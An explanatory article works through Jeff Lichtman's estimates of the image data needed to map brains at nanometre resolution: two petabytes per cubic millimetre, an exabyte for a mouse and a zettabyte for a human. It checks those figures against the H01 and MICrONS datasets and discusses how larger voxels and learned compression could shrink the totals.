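# Jeff Lichtman's Estimates of the Data Needed to Map a Whole Brain

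## How brain tissue becomes image data

Jeff Lichtman, a neuroscientist at Harvard University who maps the connections between nerve cells, has estimated how much data a map of a whole brain would take. The figures usually attributed to him are two petabytes for a cubic millimetre of brain, an exabyte for a mouse brain and a zettabyte for a human brain. All three are for the microscope images alone, before anyone traces cells through them. They come from a short calculation based mainly on the amount of tissue and the resolution of the images.

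Lichtman earned his medical degree and doctorate at Washington University in St. Louis and worked there for 30 years before moving to Harvard in 2004, according to Manning's *Jeff Lichtman Named Dean of Science*. He co-invented Brainbow, a method that makes neighbouring nerve cells glow in different colours. Harvard Magazine's *Jeff Lichtman Appointed Dean of Science* (2024) reported his appointment as dean of science, effective July 2024.

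### Neurons and connectomes

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a cell body with two kinds of extensions. The dendrites branch densely near the cell body and collect incoming signals. The axon carries the cell's own signal away, sometimes over a very long distance, and branches to reach other cells. A synapse is the site where one neuron passes its signal to the next. In the podcast interview *Jeff Lichtman on the Wiring Diagram of the Brain*, Lichtman told the physicist Sean Carroll that each neuron in the human brain receives input from something like 10,000 others and sends output to 10,000 different ones. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

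A connectome is the complete map of those connections in a whole brain or a piece of one, and connectomics is the field that makes and studies such maps. The goal of recording every connection is fairly new. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, trace the field back to 1873, when the Italian biologist Camillo Golgi found a stain that coloured individual neurons at random and left nearly all the other cells invisible. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used it to work out that signals travel through neurons in one direction, but he drew only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. The first complete connectome was of a millimetre-long roundworm with about 300 neurons, and took researchers a decade of manual work.

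### Very fine and very long

In *The Big and the Small*, an early account of what makes the brain so difficult to understand, Lichtman and Denk (2011) observed that scientists understand the relation between structure and function less well in the nervous system than in any other organ system, and asked why. Winfried Denk had helped develop one of the main methods for imaging tissue in bulk. The two researchers thought the same difficulties explained why neuroscientists were putting so much inventive effort into microscopes.

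Morgan and Lichtman (2017), in *Digital tissue and what it may reveal about the brain*, cite that review for the point that mapping connections requires both high resolution and a large volume. Most imaging methods sacrifice one for the other. Magnetic resonance imaging can cover an entire human brain, but the smallest unit of tissue it can distinguish is around a cubic millimetre, far too coarse to show a synapse. An electron microscope can show the small sacs of chemical messenger inside a synapse, but traditionally only in a tiny piece of tissue. Neither is enough to map a circuit, because an axon can narrow to a tiny fraction of a hair's width and, in a large animal, connect cells metres apart. Even a cube of tissue a tenth of a millimetre wide, which holds about 50 cell bodies, contains only parts of any one neuron's dendrites. Imaging must therefore resolve the thinnest branches throughout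 a volume large enough to contain the longest ones.

Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve the finest structures in brain tissue, because light waves spread as they pass through a lens and objects that lie too close together merge into one blur. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, put the limit at 200 to 300 nanometres sideways in the best case, and typically around 1,000 nanometres in depth. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) The blur does little harm when only a few scattered cells carry a dye, which is why Golgi's stain worked, but it ruins the image when every cell is dyed.

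Lichtman tried to get round this with Brainbow, which was meant to give each neuron its own colour so that it could be followed among its neighbours. He told Carroll that the method worked very well in the nerves outside the brain, but that the wires inside the brain are too densely packed for it. Light microscopy may still be useful there, since Tavakoli and colleagues used it to reconstruct connections after swelling the tissue, which moves its parts far enough apart for light to separate them. Lichtman based all his own estimates on imaging with electrons, whose wavelengths are thousands of times shorter than those of visible light.

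### Slices on tape

Researchers in Lichtman's laboratory begin by soaking a block of preserved brain in heavy metals such as osmium and setting it in hard resin. Osmium gathers on the thin membranes around every cell and the structures inside it. In an electron microscope, the heavy atoms deflect electrons, so the membranes stand out in the image and show the outline of every cell in view.

A diamond knife then cuts the block into sections about 30 nanometres thick, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. *Imaging ATUM ultrathin section libraries with WaferMapper* (Hayworth, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) describes the machine the laboratory built to collect them. Each section floats off the knife onto a small trough of water, where a moving plastic tape picks it up. The machine can collect 1,000 to 10,000 sections a day unattended. Researchers cut the tape into strips and stick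 them to silicon wafers. A library of 10,000 sections fits in a desk drawer. To image the sections, researchers put the wafers into a scanning electron microscope.

Sections sometimes tear or fold. Hayworth and colleagues could usually tolerate one or two damaged sections in every hundred, provided they were not adjacent. Sections also rotate or stretch a little on the tape, so software has to align each image with the next. The main rival method avoids this problem by photographing the top of the block, shaving it off and photographing the fresh surface underneath, but this destroys the tissue. Researchers can return to sections on tape years later or divide them among several microscopes.

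A single section shows only the cut ends of the wires. Lichtman compares it to a thin slice through a bowl of spaghetti and meatballs, with the meatballs as cell bodies. In the next slice, a strand that runs straight in appears in the same place, and a slanted one has shifted slightly. Colouring in the same strand on slice after slice reveals its three-dimensional shape. Software now does most of this colouring, which is called segmentation.

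### Two petabytes per cubic millimetre

Turning tissue into a quantity of data takes one more idea. A flat digital image consists of pixels, each with its own brightness. In a stack of sections each pixel also has a depth, the thickness of the section, and the resulting box of tissue is a voxel. The size of the raw images follows directly:

**bytes = (tissue volume ÷ voxel volume) × bytes per voxel**

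One byte can store 256 shades of grey, which is enough for an electron microscope image, so the last term is usually one. A gigabyte is 10^9 bytes, a terabyte is 10^12, a petabyte is 10^15, an exabyte is 10^18, and a zettabyte is 10^21.

In 2014, Lichtman and two computer scientists calculated how much image data a cubic millimetre of brain tissue would produce. Each pixel in their microscope's images covered 4 × 4 nanometres. A millimetre is a million nanometres, so an image of one square millimetre would be 250,000 pixels wide and 250,000 high. That is 62.5 billion pixels, or 62.5 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. Each section was 30 nanometres thick, so a cubic millimetre would need 33,333 sections. The images would total about 2.08 petabytes, which they rounded to two.

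The formula gives the same answer in one step. A voxel of 4 × 4 × 30 nanometres has a volume of 480 cubic nanometres, and a cubic millimetre is 10^18 cubic nanometres, so a cubic millimetre contains about 2.08 × 10^15 voxels.

The figure doesn't depend on anything specific to the brain. A cubic millimetre of liver, imaged in the same way, would also fill two petabytes. Pixel width matters a great deal because it counts twice, once for each side of the pixel. Hayworth and colleagues proposed imaging a 0.5 × 2.5 × 3 millimetre block of mouse brain with 5-nanometre pixels. Each of its 17,000 sections would need 500,000 × 600,000 pixels, for a total of about five petabytes. That is 1.33 petabytes per cubic millimetre, a drop of more than a third for one extra nanometre of pixel width. *Progress Towards Mammalian Whole-Brain Cellular Connectomics* (Mikula, 2016) uses far larger voxels and estimates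 56 petabytes for an entire mouse brain, and the formula gives the same number.

| Tissue | Voxel (nanometres) | Raw image data |
|---|---|---|
| One section, 1 square millimetre | 4 × 4 × 30 | 62.5 gigabytes |
| Cube 0.1 millimetres wide | 4 × 4 × 30 | 2.08 terabytes |
| Cube 1 millimetre wide | 4 × 4 × 30 | 2.08 petabytes |
| Block of mouse brain, 3.75 cubic millimetres (Hayworth and colleagues) | 5 × 5 × 30 | 5 petabytes |
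| Whole mouse brain, 450 cubic millimetres (Mikula) | 20 × 20 × 20 | 56 petabytes |

### Why such fine detail

The amount of data then depends on the size of the voxels. They need to be small partly because tracing requires them to be smaller than the thinnest structure being followed. Morgan and Lichtman report that at 4 × 4 × 30 nanometres they could trace circuits and identify synapses in mouse brain with little ambiguity. But Mikula points to results suggesting that 10-nanometre pixels on 30-nanometre sections are enough for reliable tracing in a mouse, though he wanted the results checked in more parts of the brain. If he is right, a laboratory that only wanted to know which neurons connect to which could manage with less than a sixth of the data that 4-nanometre pixels produce.

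Lichtman and his co-authors had a further reason in 2014 for erring on the side of too much data. Nobody has a well-developed theory of how a network of connections produces what a brain does, so nobody can say which details of the images will turn out to matter. These details might include the size of a synapse, the number of chemical sacs inside it, or the position of a cell's energy-producing parts. The researchers admitted that this preference made their storage problem worse.

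Lichtman and his co-authors knew that some of their colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. Those researchers saw the missing theory as a "show-stopper" because they thought you shouldn't start collecting data if you can't say what you expect to learn. Lichtman and his co-authors answered with the example of Galileo. His first telescopes were poor, he had no clear idea where to point them, and the data of his day were not enough to decide between the existing theories of the heavens. He still refuted the belief that the Earth lies at the centre of the universe. In their view, the larger benefit came later, when telescopes revealed galaxies and an expanding universe that no existing theory could explain. New theories followed, and those required more observations.

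The analogy is good, but it makes connectomics look a little stronger than it is. Galileo had rival theories to test, and his observations counted against one of them. According to the 2014 paper, neuroscience has no theory of similar standing that a connectome could refute. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, a 2021 critique of a later proposal to map a whole mouse brain, raises the same problem. It imagines eminent psychologists who promise to solve the mouse's brain by measuring its attention and perception ever more precisely while ignoring its neurons. Nobody would accept that plan, and the critique considers it no better to study all the neurons with hardly any conceptual work.

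Morgan and Lichtman have a more specific argument for completeness. Textbook circuit diagrams show which types of neuron connect to which, pieced together from a few cells in each of many animals. They suspect that learning affects which individual cells of a given type share a partner, a level of detail these diagrams leave out. For instance, neuron A might connect to neuron C only when neuron B does too. Sampling scattered cells would never reveal such a pattern, however many animals one used. This seems right, but it's an argument for mapping every cell in one piece of tissue, and it gives no particular support to recording each cell at a resolution of four nanometres.

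In his conversation with Carroll, Lichtman returned to the telescope and added that critics had also doubted the worth of the human genome project, and that most uses of the genome were unforeseen. Scientists who study worms and flies now use those animals' wiring diagrams constantly, which also supports his case. But Lichtman doubts that a brain has any description shorter than the brain itself. He and Carroll compared it to a dictionary, which no longer serves its purpose if you summarise it. If he is right, researchers may never have a theory that tells them what to discard. That is a strong reason to keep everything, but it fits poorly with the example of Galileo, whose data were valuable largely because they led to better theories. Lichtman has been open about his misgivings over the project's scale. Vence reported in *Big Data and the Brain* that he told a meeting of cell biologists,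 "It may be stupid to even consider doing this."

His laboratory's tape also makes the choice less stark than in the 2014 argument. Cutting permanently fixes a section's thickness, but the sections survive imaging, so a researcher can choose the pixel size later and change it. Hayworth and colleagues proposed imaging their five-petabyte block at low resolution first, finding the parts that belonged to the circuit they wanted, and re-imaging those parts at full resolution. They thought this could cut the imaging time by a factor of ten or more.

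## From two petabytes to an exabyte and a zettabyte

Lichtman and his co-authors calculated the two larger figures from the two-petabyte figure in the same 2014 article. They supposed that a complete rat cortex (the outer layer of the brain), with some white matter (the long-distance wiring beneath it), might come to 500 cubic millimetres. At two petabytes per cubic millimetre, that makes 1,000 petabytes, or an exabyte. They took a complete human cortex to be about 1,000 times larger than a rodent's, so it would need 1,000 exabytes, or a zettabyte.

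The exabyte was for only part of a rat's brain, and the zettabyte for only part of a human's. The calculation didn't involve a mouse.

### The volumes behind the totals

The figure of 500 cubic millimetres was rough. Earlier in the article, Lichtman and his co-authors had estimated imaging time using published measurements of 253 cubic millimetres for a rat's cortex and 112 for a mouse's. At 253 cubic millimetres, a rat's cortex would produce only a little over half an exabyte. White matter would have to take up almost as much room as the cortex to bring the total to 500, and rats have fairly little of it. Later in the article, they treated a cubic millimetre as one thousandth of a small mammal's cortex, which implies a cortex of 1,000 cubic millimetres. They were asking whether any computer system of the time could cope with the data, so a factor of two hardly mattered.

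The zettabyte estimate depends on the same rough figure of 500 cubic millimetres for the rat. A thousand times that is half a litre, which is about right for a human cortex. Starting from 253 cubic millimetres would have given half a zettabyte, and starting from the mouse's 112 would have given less than a quarter of one. The human estimate is reasonable because a high figure for the rat and a round multiplier happen to give roughly the right volume.

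The exabyte has since become the standard figure for a whole mouse brain, although it was originally calculated for something else. The figure is still correct because a mouse brain also measures about 500 cubic millimetres. In *Connectomics at the Nano and Petascale*, a summer-school lecture he gave in August 2019, Lichtman (2021) described the brain as a box 8 millimetres along each side, which is 512 cubic millimetres. Mikula's figure of 450 cubic millimetres would give 0.94 exabytes.

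The zettabyte figure is less accurate for a whole human brain, which has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, more than twice the half litre that Lichtman and his co-authors allowed for the cortex. At the 2014 voxel size, a whole brain would produce about 2.5 zettabytes. The table also shows the totals at 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre, the figure that people usually quote for H01, a sample of human cortex that Lichtman's laboratory imaged and Google's researchers reconstructed.

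| Tissue | Volume (cubic millimetres) | At 2.08 petabytes per cubic millimetre | At 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 112 | 0.23 exabytes | 0.16 exabytes |
| Rat cortex | 253 | 0.53 exabytes | 0.35 exabytes |
| Rat cortex with some white matter, as assumed in 2014 | 500 | 1.04 exabytes | 0.70 exabytes |
| Whole mouse brain | 500 | 1.04 exabytes | 0.70 exabytes |
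| Human cortex, as assumed in 2014 | 500,000 | 1.04 zettabytes | 0.70 zettabytes |
| Whole human brain | 1,200,000 | 2.5 zettabytes | 1.7 zettabytes |

People usually estimate the data for a human brain by multiplying the mouse figure by 1,000. In his 2019 lecture, Lichtman used that factor for neurons, with 100 million in a mouse and 100 billion in a person. But the amount of image data depends on volume, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. The volume ratio is higher than the neuron ratio because human neurons are more spread out. A zettabyte is still the right order of magnitude for a whole human brain, though too low by a factor of about two.

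### What Lichtman has said since

Lichtman himself now applies both figures to whole brains. In the 2019 lecture, he said that imaging a mouse brain with the tools he was using on human tissue would produce "about a million terabytes, which is an exabyte". A news feature on connectomics gave the same figure that year, but in the reporter's words. The reporter quoted Lichtman only as saying that a whole mouse brain would take many laboratories and was doable.

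The figure doubled a few months later. Grigori Guitchounts, a doctoral student who worked down the hall from Lichtman, wrote in Nautilus in early 2020 that a mouse brain would take up two exabytes. He had interviewed Lichtman for the essay and later referred to "Lichtman's two exabytes", but he never quoted Lichtman giving that number. He may have mistakenly multiplied a two-petabyte sample by 1,000 instead of 500. Nothing in Lichtman's own lectures or interviews supports the higher figure.

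Lichtman made his clearest statements on the human brain in two long interviews after H01's publication in 2024. In *Behind the Largest Human Brain Reconstruction to Date*, Salt asked whether anyone would ever map a whole human brain. Lichtman answered that the dataset would be closer to a zettabyte, a thousand times more than for a mouse, and that he didn't expect it to happen in his lifetime. He gave Carroll the same estimates, an exabyte for a whole mouse brain and a zettabyte for a human one.

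He told both interviewers that a zettabyte is about as much digital content as the world produces in a year. In 2014, he and his co-authors had compared it with all the information recorded in the world. The world's output of data grew many times over in the next ten years, so a zettabyte can't have matched it at both dates. The comparison gives listeners a sense of scale, but it isn't a sound basis for estimating how much storage a human brain would need.

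Other details in the interviews are just as rough. Lichtman told Salt that a whole mouse brain would need about 80,000 sections, and he told Carroll that each section would be about a terabyte. That comes to 80 petabytes, less than a tenth of an exabyte. At 30 nanometres each, 80,000 sections would also stack only 2.4 millimetres high, much too short for a mouse brain. He may have been thinking of thicker sections. An 8-millimetre cube cut at 30 nanometres would give about 267,000 sections of four terabytes each, or about an exabyte. His total is therefore sound, but it follows from the brain's volume rather than from the figures he mentions in passing.

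He also told Carroll that newer techniques might produce slices only 10 nanometres thick. With 4-nanometre pixels, slices that thin would triple the data for a mouse brain, to about three exabytes.

### Google's versions

Google's researchers have published their own figures, which people sometimes attribute to Lichtman because the two groups work together. In *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex*, Blakely and Januszewski (2021) wrote that a mouse brain is 500 times bigger than H01 and could generate an exabyte. Five hundred times 1.4 petabytes is 0.7 exabytes, so they were rounding up. Lichtman told Salt that the mouse dataset would be about 1,000 times bigger than H01, which would make it 1.4 exabytes. He also called the result an exabyte, though his multiplier gives twice as much data as theirs.

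The phrase "as much as a zettabyte" for a human brain also comes from Google. Januszewski (2023) used it in *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain*, when the company announced a new project with Harvard. A whole human brain at 4-nanometre resolution would exceed a zettabyte, although the phrase suggests an upper limit.

*Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* and similar studies now use these public datasets for research that has little to do with wiring, but Google's articles for general readers still focus on the scale of the task. Marini (2024), in *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*, repeated the zettabyte estimate for a human brain, although a chart description in the same article gives hundreds of exabytes. The lower figure would suit a human cortex at H01's 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre. Marini also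 gave an estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 terabytes (20 to 30 petabytes) for one mouse brain, which is far too little for a whole brain at this resolution. This is almost certainly a slip, because it matches Google's estimate for a single region, the hippocampus.

### H01 and the missing petabytes

All these totals are based on a figure of two petabytes per cubic millimetre, which researchers can now compare with real datasets. One such dataset, H01, comes from a piece of brain that surgeons in Boston removed from a patient with epilepsy to reach the source of the seizures deeper inside. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues published the reconstruction in *Science* in 2024 as *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. The sample is a thin slab rather than a cube because human cortex is about 3 millimetres thick and the researchers wanted all of its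 layers.

In 2019 Lichtman called H01 a two-petabyte dataset. Each section was 500,000 by 750,000 pixels, or 375 gigabytes, and he counted 5,500 sections, which makes 2.06 petabytes. This calculation applies the 2014 formula to tissue of a different shape, so it was bound to give about the same answer.

Two years later, in another summer-school lecture, *Data and Theory*, Lichtman (2021) gave no figure for a whole brain but explained H01's size more exactly. He counted 5,292 sections at about 350 gigabytes each, for a total of 1.8 petabytes. The microscope photographs each section as a mosaic of overlapping tiles, and parts of the images show only the resin around the tissue. After the researchers removed the overlaps and the empty edges, 1.4 petabytes remained.

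Lichtman gave the dimensions of the finished volume as 3 × 2 × 0.17 millimetres, or 1.02 cubic millimetres. The formula predicts 2.1 petabytes for that volume, 50% more than the real dataset. Part of the difference is due to section thickness. Dividing 0.17 millimetres by 5,292 sections gives about 32 nanometres per section, slightly more than the nominal 30, and the released dataset has voxels of 4 × 4 × 33 nanometres. With voxels of that size, the formula predicts 1.9 petabytes.

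The rest of the gap probably comes from the sample's shape. Lichtman described it as a sort of wedge, so it doesn't fill a rectangular box of those dimensions. At one byte per voxel, 1.4 petabytes covers only about 0.74 cubic millimetres. The overlaps can't explain the difference, because the formula never counted any tissue twice.

H01's 1.4 petabytes is therefore a poor number to scale up, because it is the size of the data after trimming, though people treat it as the size of a full cubic millimetre. A full cubic millimetre at H01's voxel size would take about 1.9 petabytes. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would need 0.95 exabytes and a whole human brain 2.3 zettabytes. Both are much closer to the totals at the 2014 rate than to those in the right-hand column of the table.

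### The mouse cortex

MICrONS is a dataset of similar size from the visual cortex of a mouse. In April 2019, staff at the Allen Institute in Seattle celebrated the end of its imaging with balloons that spelled "2PB". The MICrONS Consortium published its main account, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, in *Nature* in 2025. The paper describes more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, along with the activity of around 75,000 neurons, which the researchers recorded while the mouse was awake and watching videos.

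This time the formula's estimate is too low. The tissue measured 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetres in the living animal, or 0.93 cubic millimetres. According to *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, the voxels were 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres. The sections were a third thicker than Lichtman and his co-authors had assumed, so the formula predicts only 1.45 petabytes. Yet *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a paper on the storage needed for maps of the brain's synapses, gives the dataset's size as more than two petabytes. The excess may well consist of overlapping images and empty edges, like those the H01 researchers trimmed.

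*On human nanoscale synaptome* also multiplies the two petabytes by 500 to get an exabyte for 500 cubic millimetres. This is better evidence than most repetitions of the figure, since it starts from images of a real mouse brain. It doesn't quite confirm the 2014 calculation, though, because thicker sections reduce the total by about as much as overlaps increase it.

| Dataset | Volume (cubic millimetres) | Voxel (nanometres) | Formula | Reported size |
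|---|---|---|---|---|
| H01, human cortex | 1.02 (box around the sample) | 4 × 4 × 33 | 1.9 petabytes | 1.8 petabytes before trimming, 1.4 after |
| MICrONS, mouse cortex | 0.93 | 4 × 4 × 40 | 1.45 petabytes | more than 2 petabytes |
| Mouse hippocampus | 10 to 15 | 4 × 4 × 30 (assumed) | 21 to 31 petabytes | 20 to 25 petabytes (estimates) |

Two petabytes per cubic millimetre is therefore a good working figure for images at 4 nanometres, but a laboratory planning its storage also needs to know how thick its sections are and whether it will keep the overlaps.

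### The mouse hippocampus and beyond

The next test is about ten times larger. In September 2023, Google and a group of universities led by Harvard announced a five-year, $33 million project to map the hippocampal formation of a mouse, a region that helps the animal form memories and navigate. Januszewski estimated that the project would produce 25 petabytes of data. He put the region's volume at 10 to 15 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. At the 2014 rate, 12 cubic millimetres would produce exactly 25 petabytes, so he probably used that rate rather than making an independent estimate.

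*Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Lichtman co-wrote, puts the hippocampus at about 20 petabytes. Januszewski's figure may differ only because it was for the hippocampal formation, which includes some neighbouring areas. Lichtman had told Salt that the project would cover 10 cubic millimetres, which gives about 21 petabytes. If the region makes up 2 to 3 per cent of the brain, 20 to 25 petabytes implies between 0.7 and 1.25 exabytes for the whole brain.

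In a paper published in November 2025, Yang and colleagues reported that the team was still imaging the hippocampus. They described the project as moving towards a whole-mouse-brain dataset "approaching" an exabyte. This is slightly more cautious than the exabyte Lichtman cites in his talks, and is consistent with the 0.94 or 0.95 exabytes that a slightly smaller brain or slightly thicker sections would produce.

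Jain and Lichtman gave a looser estimate in early 2026. They pointed out that a cubic millimetre is far less than 1 per cent of a mouse brain, so mapping the whole brain would take connectomics from datasets measured in petabytes to datasets measured in exabytes. They wrote that many laboratories were still trying to devise a way to do it.

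## What the figures measure, and what would make them smaller

The exabyte estimated for a mouse brain is the size of the images of that brain. The wiring diagram that researchers would draw from them is far smaller, and nobody has measured how much information a living brain stores. The image total can't be a measure of memory, because the same volume of liver, imaged the same way, would produce as much data. These quantities are easy to confuse. Lichtman himself joked to Carroll that no scientist could fit everything published about the firing of nerve cells into a "minuscule little zettabyte-sized" head, although his zettabyte is an estimate for images of a brain.

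### The wiring diagram

In 2014, Lichtman and his co-authors described two steps for turning labelled images into a wiring diagram. The first reduces each neuron to a branching skeleton, which they called a layout graph. It records where every branch and synapse lies, how thick the branches are and how many sacs of neurotransmitter each synapse contains. The second drops most of the geometry and leaves a connectivity graph, whose nodes are neurons and whose links are synapses.

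They also estimated the size of the graph for a small mammal's cortex. They assumed 20 million neurons with 10,000 synapses each, or 200 billion synapses, and allowed about 64 bytes for each neuron or synapse. Their article gives the total as 8 terabytes, but 200 billion times 64 bytes is 12.8 terabytes, and the neurons add only about a gigabyte. The error doesn't matter, because 64 bytes is a generous allowance. Identifying one neuron among 20 million takes 25 bits, so eight bytes are enough to identify the neurons at both ends of a synapse, and the other 56 can hold its position, size and strength. Either total is roughly 100,000 times smaller than an exabyte.

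Real datasets give similar ratios. At 64 bytes each, the half a billion synapses in MICrONS would take up about 32 gigabytes, around 60,000 times less than the two petabytes of images. Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, started with more than 20 terabytes of images of a fruit fly's brain. They ended with a graph of 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses that fills 26 megabytes, according to the review *The evolution of Big Data in neuroscience and neurology*. That is close to a million-fold reduction, but it leaves only 1.3 bytes per synapse, so the graph presumably merges all the synapses between the same two neurons into one link. At 64 bytes per synapse, the graph would fill 1.3 gigabytes and the reduction would be about 16,000-fold.

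The size of a wiring diagram therefore depends heavily on what its makers include. Many users need very little data. Scheffer and colleagues give the example of a biologist who wants to know which neurons receive signals from a particular cell. The answer fits on a single page.

### What a brain stores

The amount of information a brain stores is harder to estimate. A forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, allows 1,000 bits for the properties of each neuron, such as the strength of input it needs before it fires. For a human brain that comes to about 10^14 bits, or 12.5 terabytes, which the post describes as negligible compared with the wiring. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to model whole brains on computers, gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. Identifying which of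 the brain's 86 billion neurons is on the far side of a synapse takes 37 bits. A bare list of a person's connections would then need between half a petabyte and five petabytes, at most 1/200,000 of a zettabyte.

Even that figure is only the size of a list of connections, some of which may store nothing useful. Lichtman told Carroll about a study of roughly a dozen genetically identical worms, in which about 40% of the connections between cells were unique to each animal. Most of these were very weak, often a single synapse, while the strong connections appeared in every worm. He thought the weak ones might be noise, or might just keep cells active.

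The list also omits the sensitivity of neurons and synapses, which experience can increase without changing the wiring, and the timing of signals, which influences their effect. Lichtman says the diagram shows where information could flow but not how it flows. A connectivity graph could therefore overstate what a brain has stored, by including accidental connections, or understate it, by omitting strengths and timing. Lichtman does not try to settle this question with his totals.

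### Larger voxels

The simplest way to shrink the images is to record less detail. Doubling the width of a cubic voxel cuts the data to an eighth. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) assumes cubes 18 nanometres wide at one byte each, which gives 85.7 petabytes for a mouse brain and 205.7 exabytes for a human one. Its voxels have about twelve times the volume of the 2014 voxel, which accounts for the whole difference from Lichtman's exabyte.

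Zanichelli and colleagues calculate about an exabyte of data for a mouse brain at 10 nanometres and 64 petabytes at 25, assuming two bytes per voxel. The electronic text of their report gives the voxel count at 10 nanometres as 5 × 10^11, which would produce only a terabyte. This must be a printing or copying error, because a brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 voxels of that size, and the report correctly gives 500 petavoxels elsewhere. Their web summary gives half an exabyte for the mouse and 1 to 1.4 zettabytes for a human. These are half the amounts in the full report, most likely because they assumed one byte per voxel in the summary.

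| Estimate | Voxel (nanometres) | Bytes per voxel | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 voxel size | 4 × 4 × 30 | 1 | 1.04 exabytes | 2.5 zettabytes |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 8 × 8 × 8 | 1 | almost 1 exabyte | 2.3 zettabytes (by the same formula) |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | 10 × 10 × 10 | 2 | 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| Collins and colleagues | 18 × 18 × 18 | 1 | 85.7 petabytes | 205.7 exabytes |
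| Zanichelli and colleagues | 25 × 25 × 25 | 2 | 64 petabytes | 128 to 180 exabytes |

The first three rows all give an exabyte for the mouse because they happen to assume similar volumes of tissue per byte, at 480, 512 and 500 cubic nanometres. Their voxels have quite different shapes, and one estimate uses twice as many bytes for each. Another combination of voxel size and bytes per voxel could give a different total that would be just as correct.

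The main risk of coarser voxels is errors in tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers usually ask for voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between the two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. With 18-nanometre voxels, the thinnest axons are less than three voxels across. With 25-nanometre voxels, they are two voxels across and the synaptic gap is about one. A voxel that straddles a membrane averages it with whatever lies on either side, so two axons that touch can blur into one.

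Collins and colleagues treat 18 nanometres as the upper limit for tracing and call their voxel sizes best-case figures. An image can be blurrier than its voxel size suggests, and tracing also depends on contrast, uniform staining and how many sections the cutting damages. Their estimate of 86 petabytes is therefore roughly the data needed to trace only the wiring of a mouse brain, with tissue in excellent condition. Images at any of these voxel sizes miss some details. Gap junctions, where two neurons make direct electrical contact, are only about 2 nanometres wide, and ordinary electron microscope images show little about which receptor molecules a synapse contains.

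### Learned compression

Another approach is to take the images at full resolution but store them in fewer bytes. Yang and colleagues, working in Lichtman's laboratory, trained a neural network to compress images from H01 and from a mouse's cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. One part of the network, the encoder, takes a tile of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and halves its width and height several times. Each point in the smaller grid describes a patch of the original tile with 96 numbers. The encoder compares those numbers with a codebook of 256 standard sets, learned during training, and keeps only the code number of the closest match. To recover the picture, a decoder looks up each code number in the codebook and rebuilds the tile.

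With 256 possible values, a code fits in one byte, the same as a pixel, so the saving equals the number of pixels in each patch. Halving the tile's width and height twice leaves 256 × 256 codes, a 16-fold saving, and halving them five times leaves 32 × 32 codes, which reduces the tile from a megabyte to a kilobyte.

| Compression ratio | Grid of codes per tile | Width of tissue per code, with 4-nanometre pixels | Similarity to original (H01) | Size of one exabyte after compression |
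|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 × 256 | 16 nanometres | 0.982 | 62.5 petabytes |
| 64 | 128 × 128 | 32 nanometres | 0.914 | 15.6 petabytes |
| 256 | 64 × 64 | 64 nanometres | 0.728 | 3.9 petabytes |
| 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 128 nanometres | 0.459 | 1 petabyte |

The similarity score compares the structure of two images, and a score of 1 means they are identical. AVIF, a standard format for compressing photographs, did very slightly better at 16-fold and 64-fold compression, but the researchers found it impractical at 128-fold and above.

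Images can lose most of their fine texture and still show what a researcher is looking for, so a score as low as 0.459 doesn't necessarily make them useless. Yang and colleagues trained the same synapse-detecting program three times on original H01 images and three times on images compressed 512-fold. It averaged 94.1% accuracy on the originals and 93.9% on the compressed images, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. (The paper describes keeping half the codes in the 64 × 64 grid and labels the result 128-fold compression, but that step would give 512-fold.) Synapses may survive compression well because they are fairly large, at 200 to 800 nanometres across. At 512-fold compression, a whole mouse brain would take up about two petabytes, as much as one cubic millimetre does uncompressed.

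There is much less evidence on tracing. The researchers tested segmentation only within single flat images of the cerebellum, where the results barely changed between 16-fold and 256-fold compression. They scored those results against labels from another program rather than against human tracing. They didn't follow neurons from one section to the next, or compare a wiring diagram made from compressed images with one made from the originals. Those tests would be far harder, because an axon one millimetre long can cross more than 30,000 sections, and one wrong join assigns everything beyond it to the wrong cell. At 1,024-fold compression, each code covers a patch more than twice as wide as the thinnest axons.

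In some images, the decoder also filled in membranes that were faint or broken in the original. The researchers welcomed this because it stopped the segmentation program from merging neighbouring cells. An optional second network predicts fine texture from the coarse codes without increasing the stored data. Both additions make the images look better, and the repaired membranes may often be right. But the membranes and texture are guesses based on other tissue, and a researcher who had only the compressed copy couldn't tell them from what the microscope recorded.

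Collins and colleagues report that an earlier method, by Li and colleagues, compressed electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making the subsequent segmentation significantly worse. This would reduce an exabyte to about 8 petabytes, which seems a reasonable target for a mouse brain, whereas one petabyte is still speculative. A laboratory cannot simply multiply the savings from compression and from larger voxels. Much of what compression removes is fine texture that an 18-nanometre voxel would never have recorded, so coarse images probably cannot be compressed as much.

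### Whether to keep the originals

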